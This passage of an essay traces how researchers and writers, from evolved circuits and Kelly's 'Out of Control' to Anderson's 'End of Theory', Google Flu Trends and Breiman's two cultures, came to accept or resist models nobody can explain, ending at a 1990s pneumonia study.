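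The blog post *Artificial evolution looks an awful lot like the natural kind* quotes a popular account of what Thompson found when he examined the circuit. It used only 37 of its 100 logic gates, many of them in strange feedback loops. Five cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet when he disabled any one of them, the circuit stopped distinguishing the tones. The same configuration didn't work reliably on other chips of the same type.

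Thompson had already learned which cells mattered by disabling parts of the circuit, although the popular account calls it baffling. Its failures on other chips suggest that it depended on physical properties of one particular chip, which a wiring diagram leaves out. These tests don't explain how the five apparently disconnected cells affected the output. They do show a practical drawback of selecting only for results. Thompson didn't select for circuits that worked on more than one chip, so the circuit he got often failed on others.

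### Mitchell's review of Kelly

Melanie Mitchell, one of the three researchers who explained the majority vote, criticised *Out of Control* in a review titled "Mystifying the Net" in the October 1995 issue of *Technology Review* (Mitchell, 1995). She wrote as an ally, since she then directed the Adaptive Computation Program at the Santa Fe Institute and believed strongly that biologically inspired methods were the future of computing.

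She enjoyed Kelly's stories about research and found his excitement contagious, though it sometimes made him less accurate. Her main objection was to his philosophy. She quoted a passage in which he says that the Net, which he always capitalises, conveys "a power beyond understanding". She then restated it without the praise: networks have many connected parts, people can use them to compute and to model nature, and their behaviour is generally hard to analyse mathematically.

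Mitchell calls Kelly's view of networks "anti-scientific" because it leaves out the goal of science, which is to understand the mechanisms behind such behaviour. Early AI researchers had promised thinking machines within ten years, and the disappointment led some people to dismiss the whole field. Mitchell also feared that an "almost religious faith in evolution" would hinder real progress in the same way.

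Mitchell's criticism fits the passage she quotes better than it fits the whole book, because Kelly also counted incomprehensibility as a disadvantage. She credits him with humility for ending on a list of difficult open questions, although she finds his "Nine Laws of God" much less humble. But his caution elsewhere doesn't make a "power beyond understanding" a scientific idea. Kelly now lists her review on his web page for *Out of Control*.

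She was not the only researcher to find the laws pretentious. Bactra Review's *The Self-Organizing Economy* makes fun of them in passing. It appears on the website of Cosma Shalizi, whom Mitchell's group thanks for helpful discussions. The joke is about Kelly's style, so it is little evidence of how researchers regarded opacity.

### Researchers who shared the enthusiasm

The evidence suggests that researchers commonly said evolved programs were opaque and treated this as a problem to study, while praise for that opacity came mostly from popular writing. The other two of the four claims about opacity don't divide as clearly between researchers and popular writers.

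Many researchers were willing to use programs they didn't fully understand. Hillis was willing to build with little understanding in 1988, and later to fly on a plane controlled by evolved software. Some researchers came close to recommending that others do without understanding too. Karl Sims, who used evolution to make computer graphics, recommended it to Kelly as a way of exploring procedures "without having to understand them". Tom Ray, a biologist who evolved small programs that copied themselves, was less cheerful and told Kelly that giving up some control was "part of the problem".

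Researchers sometimes wanted unpredictability. Yaeger generally found it annoying, but he and his colleagues at Apple hoped to produce an unpredictable ecology from simple, understandable creatures. He also wanted to be able to predict some of the ecology's behaviour.

Researchers also sometimes made claims as grand as any journalist's. Levy's *Artificial Life* (1992), a popular book on the field, quotes a co-written paper in which the physicist Doyne Farmer predicted that the arrival of artificial life would be the most significant event in history since the emergence of human beings. But his enthusiasm was for what such organisms might become, and it didn't depend on their being incomprehensible.

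Not every researcher made explanation a priority, either. Other teams evolved rules for the same majority vote, and the best rule reached about 86% accuracy on 149 cells. Crutchfield and colleagues complain that Sipper and Ruppin reported high scores without analysing how their automata achieved them. *Gene Expression Programming* (2001) presents its evolved rules for the task as an advance because they scored about 82.5%, more than any human-written rule. Researchers who compete on accuracy need not praise opacity or oppose explanation, but they have little reason to spend months finding out how the winning rule works.

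## Did Wired's 2008 "End of Theory" essay make the same case?

The essay made the same case only in part. Researchers who compete on accuracy can leave a winning rule unexplained, and *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008) proposed that science as a whole could do without explanations too. But the explanations Anderson wanted to drop were theories about the world, such as a linguist's account of grammar or a biologist's account of heredity. He hardly mentions machines that nobody could explain, which Hillis and Kelly had written about. The replies to his essay connect the two subjects, since they came about a week later from Hillis, Kelly and other writers of the 1990s.

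### How Anderson got from Google to the end of theory

According to Edge's *Chris Anderson*, a short biography, he had a physics degree, had done research at Los Alamos and had held editorial jobs at *Nature* and *Science*. He therefore knew the view of science that he attacked in his cover story for *Wired*. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. All models are wrong, as the statistician George Box said. Scientists put up with wrong models because they had no other way to explain the world.
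2. Companies such as Google now hold data by the petabyte, or million gigabytes. Nobody can picture that much data as a whole, so analysts have to treat it mathematically first and work out the context later.
3. Google has succeeded this way. Its engineers rank web pages by their incoming links without knowing why one page is better than another. They translate languages without knowing them and match advertisements to pages without assumptions about either.
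4. The same approach can replace theories of human behaviour, because companies can record what people do without asking why they do it.
5. Traditional science, meanwhile, is stuck. Physicists can't afford the experiments that would test their latest theories, and the more biologists learn, the further they get from a model that explains it.
6. Scientists can therefore stop looking for models and let computers search for patterns without any hypothesis. "Correlation is enough."
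7. The biologist Craig Venter has shown that this works. By sequencing DNA from the ocean and the air, he discovered thousands of species about which he knows almost nothing else.
8. So science can advance without unified theories or "really any mechanistic explanation at all".

Google's success isn't enough to support Anderson's claim about science. An advertiser only has to predict who will click. If people who read about tents also click on advertisements for stoves, the company can profit without knowing why, and it will notice within days if the pattern stops. Scientists often want to know what would happen if someone changed something, and they may not be able to learn that from data collected before the change.

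Anderson's complaint about physics doesn't help his case either. A reader commenting on *The End of Theory? Not Likely* (2008), a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), noticed that he describes scientists as having too much data in one paragraph and physicists as having too little in another. Both could be true, since some fields have far more data than others. But physicists who can't afford an experiment have no results to search for correlations.

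The essay relies largely on its remaining example, Venter, to extend its argument from advertising to science. His method, shotgun sequencing, breaks DNA into short fragments that a machine can read, and a computer then puts the fragments in order. If one fragment ends with the same long run of letters that begins another, the computer treats them as neighbours. This assumes such a match is unlikely to be a coincidence, which isn't always true, because genomes contain repeated stretches. Biologists also need to know how much DNA varies within a species before they can call an unfamiliar sequence a new one. When Venter guesses from similar sequences that two organisms share an ancestor, he relies on the theory of evolution.

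Venter himself went beyond correlation. John Brockman's introduction to Anderson's essay on the website Edge quotes Venter saying in August 2007 that his ocean expedition had found roughly six million new genes, doubling the number in public databases. He then asked whether the data could be used to describe life's most recent common ancestor, and said he thought there might have been thousands of such ancestors.

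### What Norvig did and didn't say

Anderson's strongest support came from Peter Norvig, Google's research director, whom he quotes as saying, "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them."

In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig calls this a silly statement that he never made and doesn't agree with. By his account, *Wired*'s fact-checkers asked whether he had told a conference in March 2008 that all models are wrong "and you don't need them anyway". He replied that he had quoted Box's own words. His point was that if a model will be wrong anyway, a computer may as well learn one quickly from the data and save a person the work of deriving it. *Wired* then printed a sentence that matched neither the fact-checkers' version nor his answer.

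Norvig admits he doesn't remember exactly how he put the point at the conference. But the magazine had asked him about one wording and then printed another, so the sentence can hardly be a careful quotation. He also says that when he met Anderson later that summer and asked about the essay, Anderson told him, "I was going for a reaction."

The misquotation matters because it changes what the claim implies about opacity. If Google's engineers succeeded without a model, there would be nothing for anyone to understand, whereas people may or may not be able to make sense of a model that a computer learned. Norvig thinks the article should have been about the difficulty of understanding what a complex model implies.

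He illustrates it with an old AI joke. Sussman, then a novice, is training a neural network to play tic-tac-toe, and has wired it randomly because he doesn't want it to have any preconceptions. Minsky shuts his eyes. When Sussman asks why, Minsky replies, "So that the room will be empty." Norvig takes this to mean that the network did have preconceptions, but nobody understood what they were.

Spelling correction shows how much theory a supposedly theory-free program can contain. *The Google Way of Science*, a 2008 post on Kelly's blog The Technium, describes Google's spelling checker as nothing but data on how many people, for each spelling, said "yes" when Google asked if they had meant some other word. Norvig says that programmers who build a spelling corrector from data still need a model. The usual one assumes that a word's likelihood depends on the words just before it, that word frequencies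 stay stable over time, and that small slips are more common than large ones.

Suppose someone types "a letter form my aunt". A list of misspellings won't catch the mistake, because "form" is a real word. But a program that has counted pairs of words in a large body of text will suggest "from", because "letter from" is far more common than "letter form" and swapping two neighbouring letters is a small slip. Although nobody wrote a rule about this word, someone decided that the program should take account of neighbouring words and the size of the slip, which is a minimal theory of how people write and mistype.

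### Is correlation enough?

Anderson anticipated the objection that correlation isn't causation and answered that enough data makes it obsolete. More data does help with one part of the problem, coincidence. If researchers compare 10,000 unrelated quantities, they make about 50 million comparisons. A test that lets through one coincidence in a thousand will report about 50,000 false patterns. With more observations of each quantity, chance correlations get weaker, so the researchers can use a much stricter test.

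A large sample doesn't help when a correlation is real but misleading. Suppose patients who receive a strong antibiotic die more often than patients who receive a mild one, because doctors save the strong drug for the sickest. Ten million hospital records would make this pattern almost certain. A hospital could use it to predict which patients are in danger, but some of those patients would die if the hospital blamed the drug and stopped prescribing it. *Edge 248* (2008) quotes a statistics blogger who says that when treatments are compared, no sample is large enough to remove worries about whether the groups were alike to begin with. The blogger also concedes that Anderson "has a point", because statistical models fill the gaps between observations and matter less as the gaps close.

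Scientists also need theory before they have any data to search. *What Good is a Theory?*, by the physicist Sean Carroll (2008), gives an example, though mainly to show how unwieldy the new data sets were. It notes that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would produce 10 petabytes of data a second and store about 15 petabytes a year, so a year's archive would equal a second and a half of output. A system called the trigger has to decide almost instantly which events to keep. Physicists can't program it without some idea of what an interesting event looks like, and no algorithm can later recover an interesting event that the trigger discarded.

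CITP drew the opposite conclusion from Anderson about the flood of data. It argued that theory and experiment advance together, so a great age for one should be a great age for the other. Venter's behaviour fits this rather well, since he began to theorise about his genes almost as soon as he had counted them.

### Not understanding a subject and not understanding a program

None of these objections concerns opaque machines. Anderson proposed to give up theories of a subject, such as language or advertising. Hillis had given up an explanation of a program. People can do either without the other:

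| | Someone can explain the program | No one can explain the program |
|---|---|---|
| People have a good theory of the subject | Predicting eclipses from the laws of motion | Hillis's evolved sorting programs |
| People have no good theory of the subject | Ranking web pages by counting links, as Anderson describes it | A large language model that writes jokes |

Hillis couldn't explain how his evolved sorting programs worked, although mathematicians understand sorting very well. In Anderson's example, anybody can understand a program that counts links, but the count doesn't tell them why a page deserves its links. Google's real ranking system was more complicated, but Anderson's argument doesn't depend on the complications. A reader could agree with his entire essay and still insist on understanding each line of code that Google runs.

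So the four claims about opacity apply to Anderson only if "it" means the world. He thinks no model can explain what researchers have found in biology, and he permits scientists to carry on anyway. He also tells them to stop looking for models. He comes close to praising opacity when he admires Google for not pretending to know anything about the culture of advertising. But he mentions evolution only as part of biology, and he has no interest in machines that live or escape control. A search company that tracks people "with unprecedented fidelity" is nothing like Kelly's creator, who gives up control.

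Like the earlier writers, Anderson trusts results over explanations. He and Kelly also both worked at *Wired*, although he names neither Kelly nor Hillis. He uses a slogan that both would have recognized. The introduction to his essay says that in the era of big data, "more isn't just more. More is different." Kelly had given a section of *Hive Mind* almost the same title.

The slogan "More Is Different" is poor evidence that Chris Anderson took his argument from Kelly. The physicist Philip Anderson had made it famous as the title of a 1972 article in *Science*, so any later writer could have got it from him. Kelly used the idea to mean that new behaviour appears when many parts interact, whereas Chris Anderson meant that new methods become possible when a company has many records, even if the records don't interact.

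### The writers of the 1990s reply

Brockman, who had published Hillis's essay on evolved minds in *The Third Culture*, also ran Edge. He reprinted Anderson's essay there on 30 June 2008, and fourteen people responded, including Kelly, Hillis and the historian of technology George Dyson.

Kelly thought Anderson had exaggerated. In a reply written while Anderson's essay was circulating in Edge's email edition, Kelly predicted that the new approach would be one more tool and wouldn't replace existing methods. He wanted to call it "Correlative Analytics" because "The End of Theory" describes only what is missing.

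In the longer version on his blog, Kelly gives a more interesting reason for the new name, which is that such systems may have a model after all. Even if nobody who built Google's Chinese translator had a theory of Chinese, the system as a whole might contain an implicit one that they couldn't access. He writes that "since it works it is not worth trying to uncover it", and sums up the change as "the end of theories we understand".

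With these remarks, Kelly turns Anderson's essay into one about opacity. He also goes further than in *Out of Control*, where he counted incomprehensibility as a disadvantage. The line about not uncovering the model states the precept as plainly as any of the 1990s writers did. His only argument for it is that the system works, but people look for a hidden model partly to find out when the system will stop working.

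He is less certain elsewhere in the same post. He says doctors can often predict the course of an illness and treat the symptoms without finding the cause. He asks whether this counts as science if other people can't build on it, and answers, "We don't know yet." His example of translation without knowledge is also weaker than it looks. Norvig had boasted to him that nobody who worked on the Chinese translator spoke Chinese, but Google trained its translation software on documents already translated by people who knew both languages.

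Dyson had also written about evolving machines in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), which treats the internet as a place where code multiplies and adapts. Salon (1997) quotes him calling the protocols that carry internet traffic a "particularly virulent strain of symbiotic code". Salon's reviewer expected evolution on the network to produce programs that would "astound and baffle us".

In his reply to Anderson, which Kelly quotes, Dyson says that a model has to work and that we have to understand it. He thinks systems such as Google were beginning to grasp reality in ways that worked but that we didn't understand. The version in *Edge 248* adds that humanity's "true destiny" may be to build a highly successful intelligence, "whether we understand how it works or not". Dyson is evidently happy to accept opacity here, but he admires the intelligence, and he doesn't suggest in his reply that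 it would be worth less if people came to understand it.

Hillis told Edge that he could not see "even a little bit of truth" in Anderson's claim that hypotheses, models and tests were becoming obsolete, though he had perhaps the best reason of the three to agree, having been willing to trust his life to evolved software. He shared Anderson's enthusiasm for huge data sets and parallel computing, but he expected scientists to use them as they had always used observations. They would find a simple pattern, guess that it held elsewhere, check, and make a new model when the guess failed.

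Hillis's views were consistent. He had never proposed to do without theories of nature, and a machine that nobody understands can be a useful tool for scientists who still want to understand the world.

Douglas Rushkoff, who had written about internet culture since the early 1990s, was the most hostile of the respondents quoted in *Edge 248*. During the 2004 US election he watched market research firms sort voters by whether they owned a cat or a dog and whether their cars had two doors or four. He says the analysts regarded logic as a distraction and cared only about correlations. The experience made him cynical about the whole "bottom-up" approach. He also objects to Anderson's statement that Google was "right", arguing that a method that makes money in a declining industry has only proved effective for now.

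The forum gives limited support to the preparation claim. Kelly and Dyson recognised one of their own ideas in Google's methods and defended it, so the attitude survived from the 1990s into the age of big data, at least in them. Brockman says the change had been developing for years "in the Edge community in particular", and mentions a 2005 gathering where Hillis and Venter talked with Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. But they talked about DNA sequencing and energy, and Brockman had a reason to advertise his circle. Kelly's own examples suggest that the technology influenced the philosophy, since Google's spelling checker and translator already worked and he adjusted his philosophy to fit them.

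### Google Flu Trends

Google soon provided a test of the claim that correlation is enough. In November 2008 it launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the amount of flu in the United States from what people searched for. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled the official figures from doctors' reports of flu-like illness, which took one to two weeks to appear.

Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues explained the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They took 50 million common search queries and had computers check how closely each one followed the CDC's past figures in nine regions. They kept the 45 best and added them together to get the share of all searches that were related to flu. Then they fitted a straight line:

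log-odds of a flu-like visit = *a* + *b* × log-odds of a flu-related search

The log-odds of a share *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), a standard transformation that keeps a straight-line fit from predicting shares below 0% or above 100%. The only numbers to estimate were *a* and *b*. On weeks the team held back from the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 would be a perfect match. Google could also produce its estimates within about a day.

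This was close to what Anderson proposed, since computers chose the queries and nobody needed a theory of how flu spreads. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues, describes the later errors of Google Flu Trends. It missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which arrived outside the usual season, and Google revised the model. From August 2011, the new version overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

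Lazer and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a simple forecast that used only the CDC's figures from earlier weeks. The simple forecast had an average error of 0.311, against 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232. So the searches contained useful information, but Google would have done better to add them to the CDC's data than to rely on them alone.

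They suggest two reasons for the failure. Google's engineers had searched 50 million queries for the best matches to only 1,152 data points, so some queries were bound to match by accident. The developers had already had to remove searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with that of flu. They knew that basketball doesn't cause fever, which is a small piece of theory, but had no equally easy way to spot every other coincidence. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest more health-related searches, so users could search for flu more often even when no more of them were ill.

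The engineers behind Google Flu Trends understood their program, so it was not opaque in the way evolved programs and neural networks are. Its formula has two fitted numbers, and they knew what both did. Outsiders couldn't check the 45 queries because Google didn't publish them, but that is what Burrell calls intentional concealment. The engineers did lack a good enough theory of why people search.

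The episode still weakens Kelly's argument that a hidden model isn't worth uncovering if it works. Google Flu Trends worked very well on data that its makers had held back for testing, but it failed when conditions changed. An engineer who knows why a model works has some chance of foreseeing such a failure, but if nobody understands the model, people may not discover the problem until it makes errors.

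### Who believed it afterwards?

Few people seem to have defended Anderson's essay as he wrote it. Many science bloggers rejected it within days. One of them, Deepak Singh, pointed out that computational biologists had used similar methods for years, and he called talk of the death of the scientific method sensationalist. Norvig credits Anderson with noticing an important development but says that even Anderson didn't believe the thesis. It lasted mainly as a position for critics to cite and refute.

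Kelly's version, in which the theories exist but no one understands them, did better. The internet writer David Weinberger took up a similar idea once machine learning became more successful. In *Alien knowledge* (2017), he argues that machines can be more accurate than people in some situations while "thinking" in ways that people can't follow. The Berkman Klein Center's *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (2019) introduces an excerpt from his book *Everyday Chaos*, in which he says we need to give up our insistence on always understanding the world. He treats this as a sacrifice made for the benefits, much as Hillis had treated the loss of understanding in the 1990s.

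Dyson later became less cheerful. *George Dyson on three laws of artificial intelligence* reprints a passage in which he still says that people can build a working brain without fully understanding one, but now calls this a loophole that no amount of supervision by programmers can close. He concludes that our relationship with true AI will always be "a matter of faith, not proof". His premise doesn't support that conclusion, because people can build something before they understand it and study it afterwards, as Crutchfield and colleagues did with their evolved automata.

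## Did machine learning come to accept opaque models for its own reasons?

Machine-learning researchers came to accept models they couldn't explain mostly because those models made fewer mistakes on shared tests. Some of them had begun to judge programs this way in the 1970s, before Langton named artificial life, so their history is the strongest alternative to the preparation claim. But they gave up understanding in stages, and at first they gave up only a theory of language and still understood their own programs.

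### Counting words at IBM

Speech recognition had a bad reputation around 1970. In *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's work on dictation, Mark Liberman blames much of this on John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he wrote to an acoustics journal that most people who built speech recognisers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that their elaborate systems failed in obscure ways and that nobody learned anything clear from the failures. He thought a machine that took general dictation would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

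Jelinek tried anyway. He came to IBM in 1972 from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, names only four people in the early group who knew anything about speech. The group treated the recorded sound as a garbled message and looked for the sentence most likely to have produced it:

best sentence = the sentence *W* with the largest P(*W*) × P(sound given *W*)

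P(*W*) is the probability that someone would say the sentence. An n-gram model estimates it by counting how often each word follows the few words before it in a large body of text. Suppose a recording fits "chips in port" slightly better than "ships in port", by 0.6 to 0.4. If the text contains "ships in port" 40 times and "chips in port" twice, the scores are 0.4 × 40 = 16 for "ships" and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for "chips", so the computer writes "ships". Norvig's spelling corrector works in much the same way.

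Many linguists thought this was hopeless. Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that no statistical model could tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one if neither had ever occurred. Liberman notes that later work proved Chomsky wrong about statistical models in general. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure the approach couldn't be useful. He began to change his mind about five years later, after meeting Jelinek regularly at conferences.

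IBM's researchers gained a program that improved as they fed it more text, without a linguist having to write more rules. In return they gave up a theory of grammar, the kind of sacrifice that Anderson later recommended to all of science. But their n-gram model wasn't opaque, because it was an enormous table of counts in which anyone could look up why the computer preferred "ships".

### Shared tests and a single score

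Jelinek's group also had an answer to Pierce's complaint that nobody learned anything. They compared algorithms on the same training and test material, with a score that a computer calculated automatically. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and turned such comparisons into a competition between research groups. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) summarises the statistician David Donoho's description of the arrangement, which he calls the common task framework:

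1. The organisers publish a set of training examples, each with its measurements and the correct answer.
2. Competitors enrol and try to find a rule that predicts the answers.
3. A referee scores the rules that they submit.

According to Liberman, DARPA mainly wanted to reassure sceptics that it wasn't paying for glamour and deceit. Some researchers complained that the constant tests felt like being back in kindergarten. But newcomers could join easily, because the organisers supplied a clear task and the data for it. The tests also gave DARPA evidence of gradual progress, which justified decades of funding before anyone had a successful product.

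*More than Marketing?* (2024) credits Kenneth Church, a computational linguist, with another explanation for the method's success. It allowed "hill climbing", in which a researcher could make a small change, see at once whether the score rose, and keep the change if it did. Church was a convert himself. When Liberman suggested in the late 1970s that he add probabilities to his grammar, Church quoted one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

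Hill climbing resembles Hillis's evolution of sorting networks, except that people propose the changes. In both, an improvement counts whether or not anyone knows why it works. A team that gets 11.8% of words wrong and can't explain anything about its system would beat a team that gets 12.0% wrong and can explain what every part contributes, because the referee scores only the predictions.

Explanations can still help a team find its next improvement, so ranking by score doesn't make them worthless. But a team gets credit as soon as its score improves, even if it can't explain why, and gets none for an explanation alone. If the next test is six months away, adjusting the system is a safer plan than looking for an explanation. In terms of the four claims about opacity, the ranking permits opacity but doesn't treat it as a virtue, since a perfectly transparent program would also win if it scored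 best.

Liberman doesn't want to give up on understanding either. Pierce believed science had to come before engineering, but Liberman suggests the order can be reversed, because programs developed by competition now let linguists study speech and text on a scale that was impossible before.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA had the authority and the money to make shared tests normal throughout AI, and that this helped machine learning replace symbolic AI. Bill Highleyman had already set out many of the principles behind such tests in a 1959 thesis on recognising handwriting. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, shared tests also spread through the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets that David Aha created as a graduate student. The repository let researchers everywhere rank their algorithms on the same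 examples.

### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, defended this way of working to statisticians. He asked them to picture nature as a box that turns inputs, such as a patient's blood tests, into an output, such as whether the patient survives. In what he called the data modelling culture, a statistician assumes a formula for what happens inside the box and uses data to estimate the numbers in the formula. In the algorithmic modelling culture, a researcher treats the inside as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts the output well on new cases. He guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture.

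Breiman had formed his views during thirteen years as a consultant. In the 1970s he worked on a project to predict dangerous ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead. The team had seven years of records and more than 450 weather variables. They fitted regression formulas to the first five years and tested them on the last two, but the formulas gave too many false alarms and the project failed.

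Another project, for the Environmental Protection Agency, went better. The agency wanted to use a compound's mass spectrum, a chart of the weights of the fragments it breaks into, to tell whether it contained chlorine. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure and set aside 5,000 for testing. Standard statistical methods worked badly because the spectra varied in length, so he used a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each question depends on the previous answers. The tree was right 95% of the time. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the man first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

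The tree's success came from knowledge as well as data. Breiman's team had researched how chlorine shows up in a spectrum and used what they learned to write the 1,500 questions that the computer could choose from. People can build knowledge into a program and still judge it by its predictions.

Breiman's best argument is that simple models often provide less understanding than they seem to. There are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 variables out of 30 for a formula, and many of the resulting formulas may predict almost equally well while differing on which variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same crime. A researcher who gives up a simple formula for a better predictor may therefore lose only one of many plausible explanations.

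### Do accuracy and simplicity conflict?

Breiman went further and claimed that, in prediction, "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". His main evidence was a comparison between single decision trees and random forests. A forest consists of many trees, perhaps a hundred, which the computer grows with some randomness in the data and in the choice of variables. Each tree votes, and the majority decides. These are some of the error rates in Breiman's tests:

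| Task | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Satellite data | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. A single tree is easy to read. He once showed one to a group of Colorado judges, and they could see from it that trials were slower in one district. It is much harder to trace how a hundred trees reached a majority.

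Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why" a model works. He tried this on the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that every patient would survive would have been wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements to estimate a probability, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest was wrong 12.3% of the time.

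Breiman then shuffled the values of one measurement at a time among patients the trees hadn't seen during training. If the predictions got much worse, the forest must have relied on that measurement. Two measurements stood out, numbers 12 and 17, which were so closely related that either could replace the other. Logistic regression had pointed to numbers 7 and 11.

The study had only 155 patients, so the gap between the two methods amounts to about eight people. Still, when Breiman gave logistic regression only measurement 12, which the forest had singled out, instead of all nineteen measurements, its error fell to 15.7%. So an opaque model can help researchers find a simple one, which makes the conflict look less permanent than his slogan suggests.

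Bruce Hoadley, who replied to Breiman in the same issue, doubted that the conflict was general. He worked at Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company that had chosen its formulas by their test results since the 1960s. Its clients insisted on formulas they could read, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve them. One of Hoadley's scorecards, which gave applicants points for 27 characteristics, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

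Breiman thought Fair, Isaac was an exception. He described a money manager who picked shares with large neural networks. The manager explained the networks to his clients by fitting decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showing them the trees. "Keeps them happy!" the manager said. Breiman commented that interpretability is "a secondary goal that can be finessed".

This is a poor defence, because if the tree and the network disagree about a share, the manager follows the network, and the clients have an explanation of a decision he didn't make. A tree that imitates a network can be useful, but only if someone checks how often the two agree.

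### What Cox and Efron replied

In a comment on Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox conceded that a black box may be best when new cases closely resemble old ones, as in short-term flood forecasting. But he warned that predictions about new conditions are unreliable without some understanding of the underlying process. One of his examples was predicting how cancer rates would change if US doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Breiman agreed with this warning, and Google Flu Trends later had the problem Cox described.

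Breiman and Cox disagreed about most other points. Breiman accused Cox of defending data models to the exclusion of other approaches and of ignoring how much algorithmic models can reveal about the data. He also pointed out that Cox had analysed four data sets in a chapter of a co-written book without measuring how accurately the models predicted. Breiman thought many of the most interesting new problems had too much data or too many variables for a statistician to start with a formal model.

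Bradley Efron, another leading statistician, was friendlier but had similar doubts. He wrote that the post office is happy with any program that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but that most statistical studies aim to find causes. For Efron, "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes". He also warned that complicated methods are "harder to criticize than simple ones". Opacity therefore helps a method's inventor, because rivals can't easily say what is wrong with it.

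Breiman answered that science moves from the simple to the complex. He argued that physicists accept Einstein's equations even though they are harder to understand than Newton's. The comparison doesn't work because Einstein's equations, though difficult to learn, are not opaque. Physicists can say what each term means and can work out what should happen in situations nobody has observed.

The debate continues. Twenty years later, Robert Kass wrote in a commentary also called *The Two Cultures* that he still sided with Cox and Efron and still found the paper "an odd combination of wise and narrow-minded". Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), a blog on causal inference, also endorses Cox and Efron's demand for causes, but describes Breiman's enthusiasm for algorithmic prediction as justified now that researchers can combine it with causal models.

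### How neural-network researchers answered the black-box complaint

Critics had the same objection to neural networks, and the usual answer was that the networks worked. Breiman says he went to his first neural network conference in 1992 in a mood of "grim skepticism", because he thought people had oversold the networks as they had once oversold AI. He came away convinced, because in talk after talk the networks beat anything he had seen on difficult prediction problems. He dates the new community to the mid-1980s and describes it as mostly young computer scientists, physicists and engineers. They worked on speech, images, handwriting and financial markets, where nobody had a believable formula, so they gave up little understanding by using an opaque model.

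Breiman also argued that nature is itself a black box, and that our own box "seems only slightly less inscrutable than nature's". If nobody understands how a disease develops, a doctor may have to choose between a mysterious network and a simple formula that is wrong. Breiman's argument is a reasonable defense of the network when the formula predicts badly, but not when the two predict about equally well.

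Others tried to find out what the networks were doing. In the 1990s, some medical researchers analysed which clinical measurements drove a network's decisions. But even a good explanation of a network may reveal little about the world. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on the same data, starting from different random weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. A perfect explanation of one solution would have differed from the explanations of the other 31.

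By 2001 he thought that neural networks were losing ground to support vector machines. These add thousands of combinations of the original measurements, such as products of pairs, and then look for the boundary that separates two groups of examples with the widest possible gap. The examples that lie on the edge of the gap are called support vectors. Vladimir Vapnik had proved that, if such a boundary exists, then on average

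error on new cases ≤ number of support vectors ÷ (number of training examples − 1)

With 10,001 training examples and an average of 200 support vectors, the expected error is at most 2%. The theorem gives researchers a reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't explain why the method put a particular patient in one group. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't answer Cox's objection.

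Many researchers left neural networks for a method that scored better and had a better theory, then came back when neural networks scored better again. Neither the opacity of neural networks nor their resemblance to brains had kept these researchers from leaving. This is what one would expect if they chose methods by test results rather than from a philosophy of letting go.

### The pneumonia study

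At least one team in the 1990s refused to use its most accurate models because nobody could explain them. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Using the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, they trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest. Of the 30% of patients the models rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other across the range the team examined.

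*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes what happened next. Rich Caruana had been one of the original researchers. The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one data set, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the data set of 14,199 patients, the network was ahead by about 0.02.

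Another of the eight methods produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. Using the rule to decide who could go home would therefore have been dangerous.

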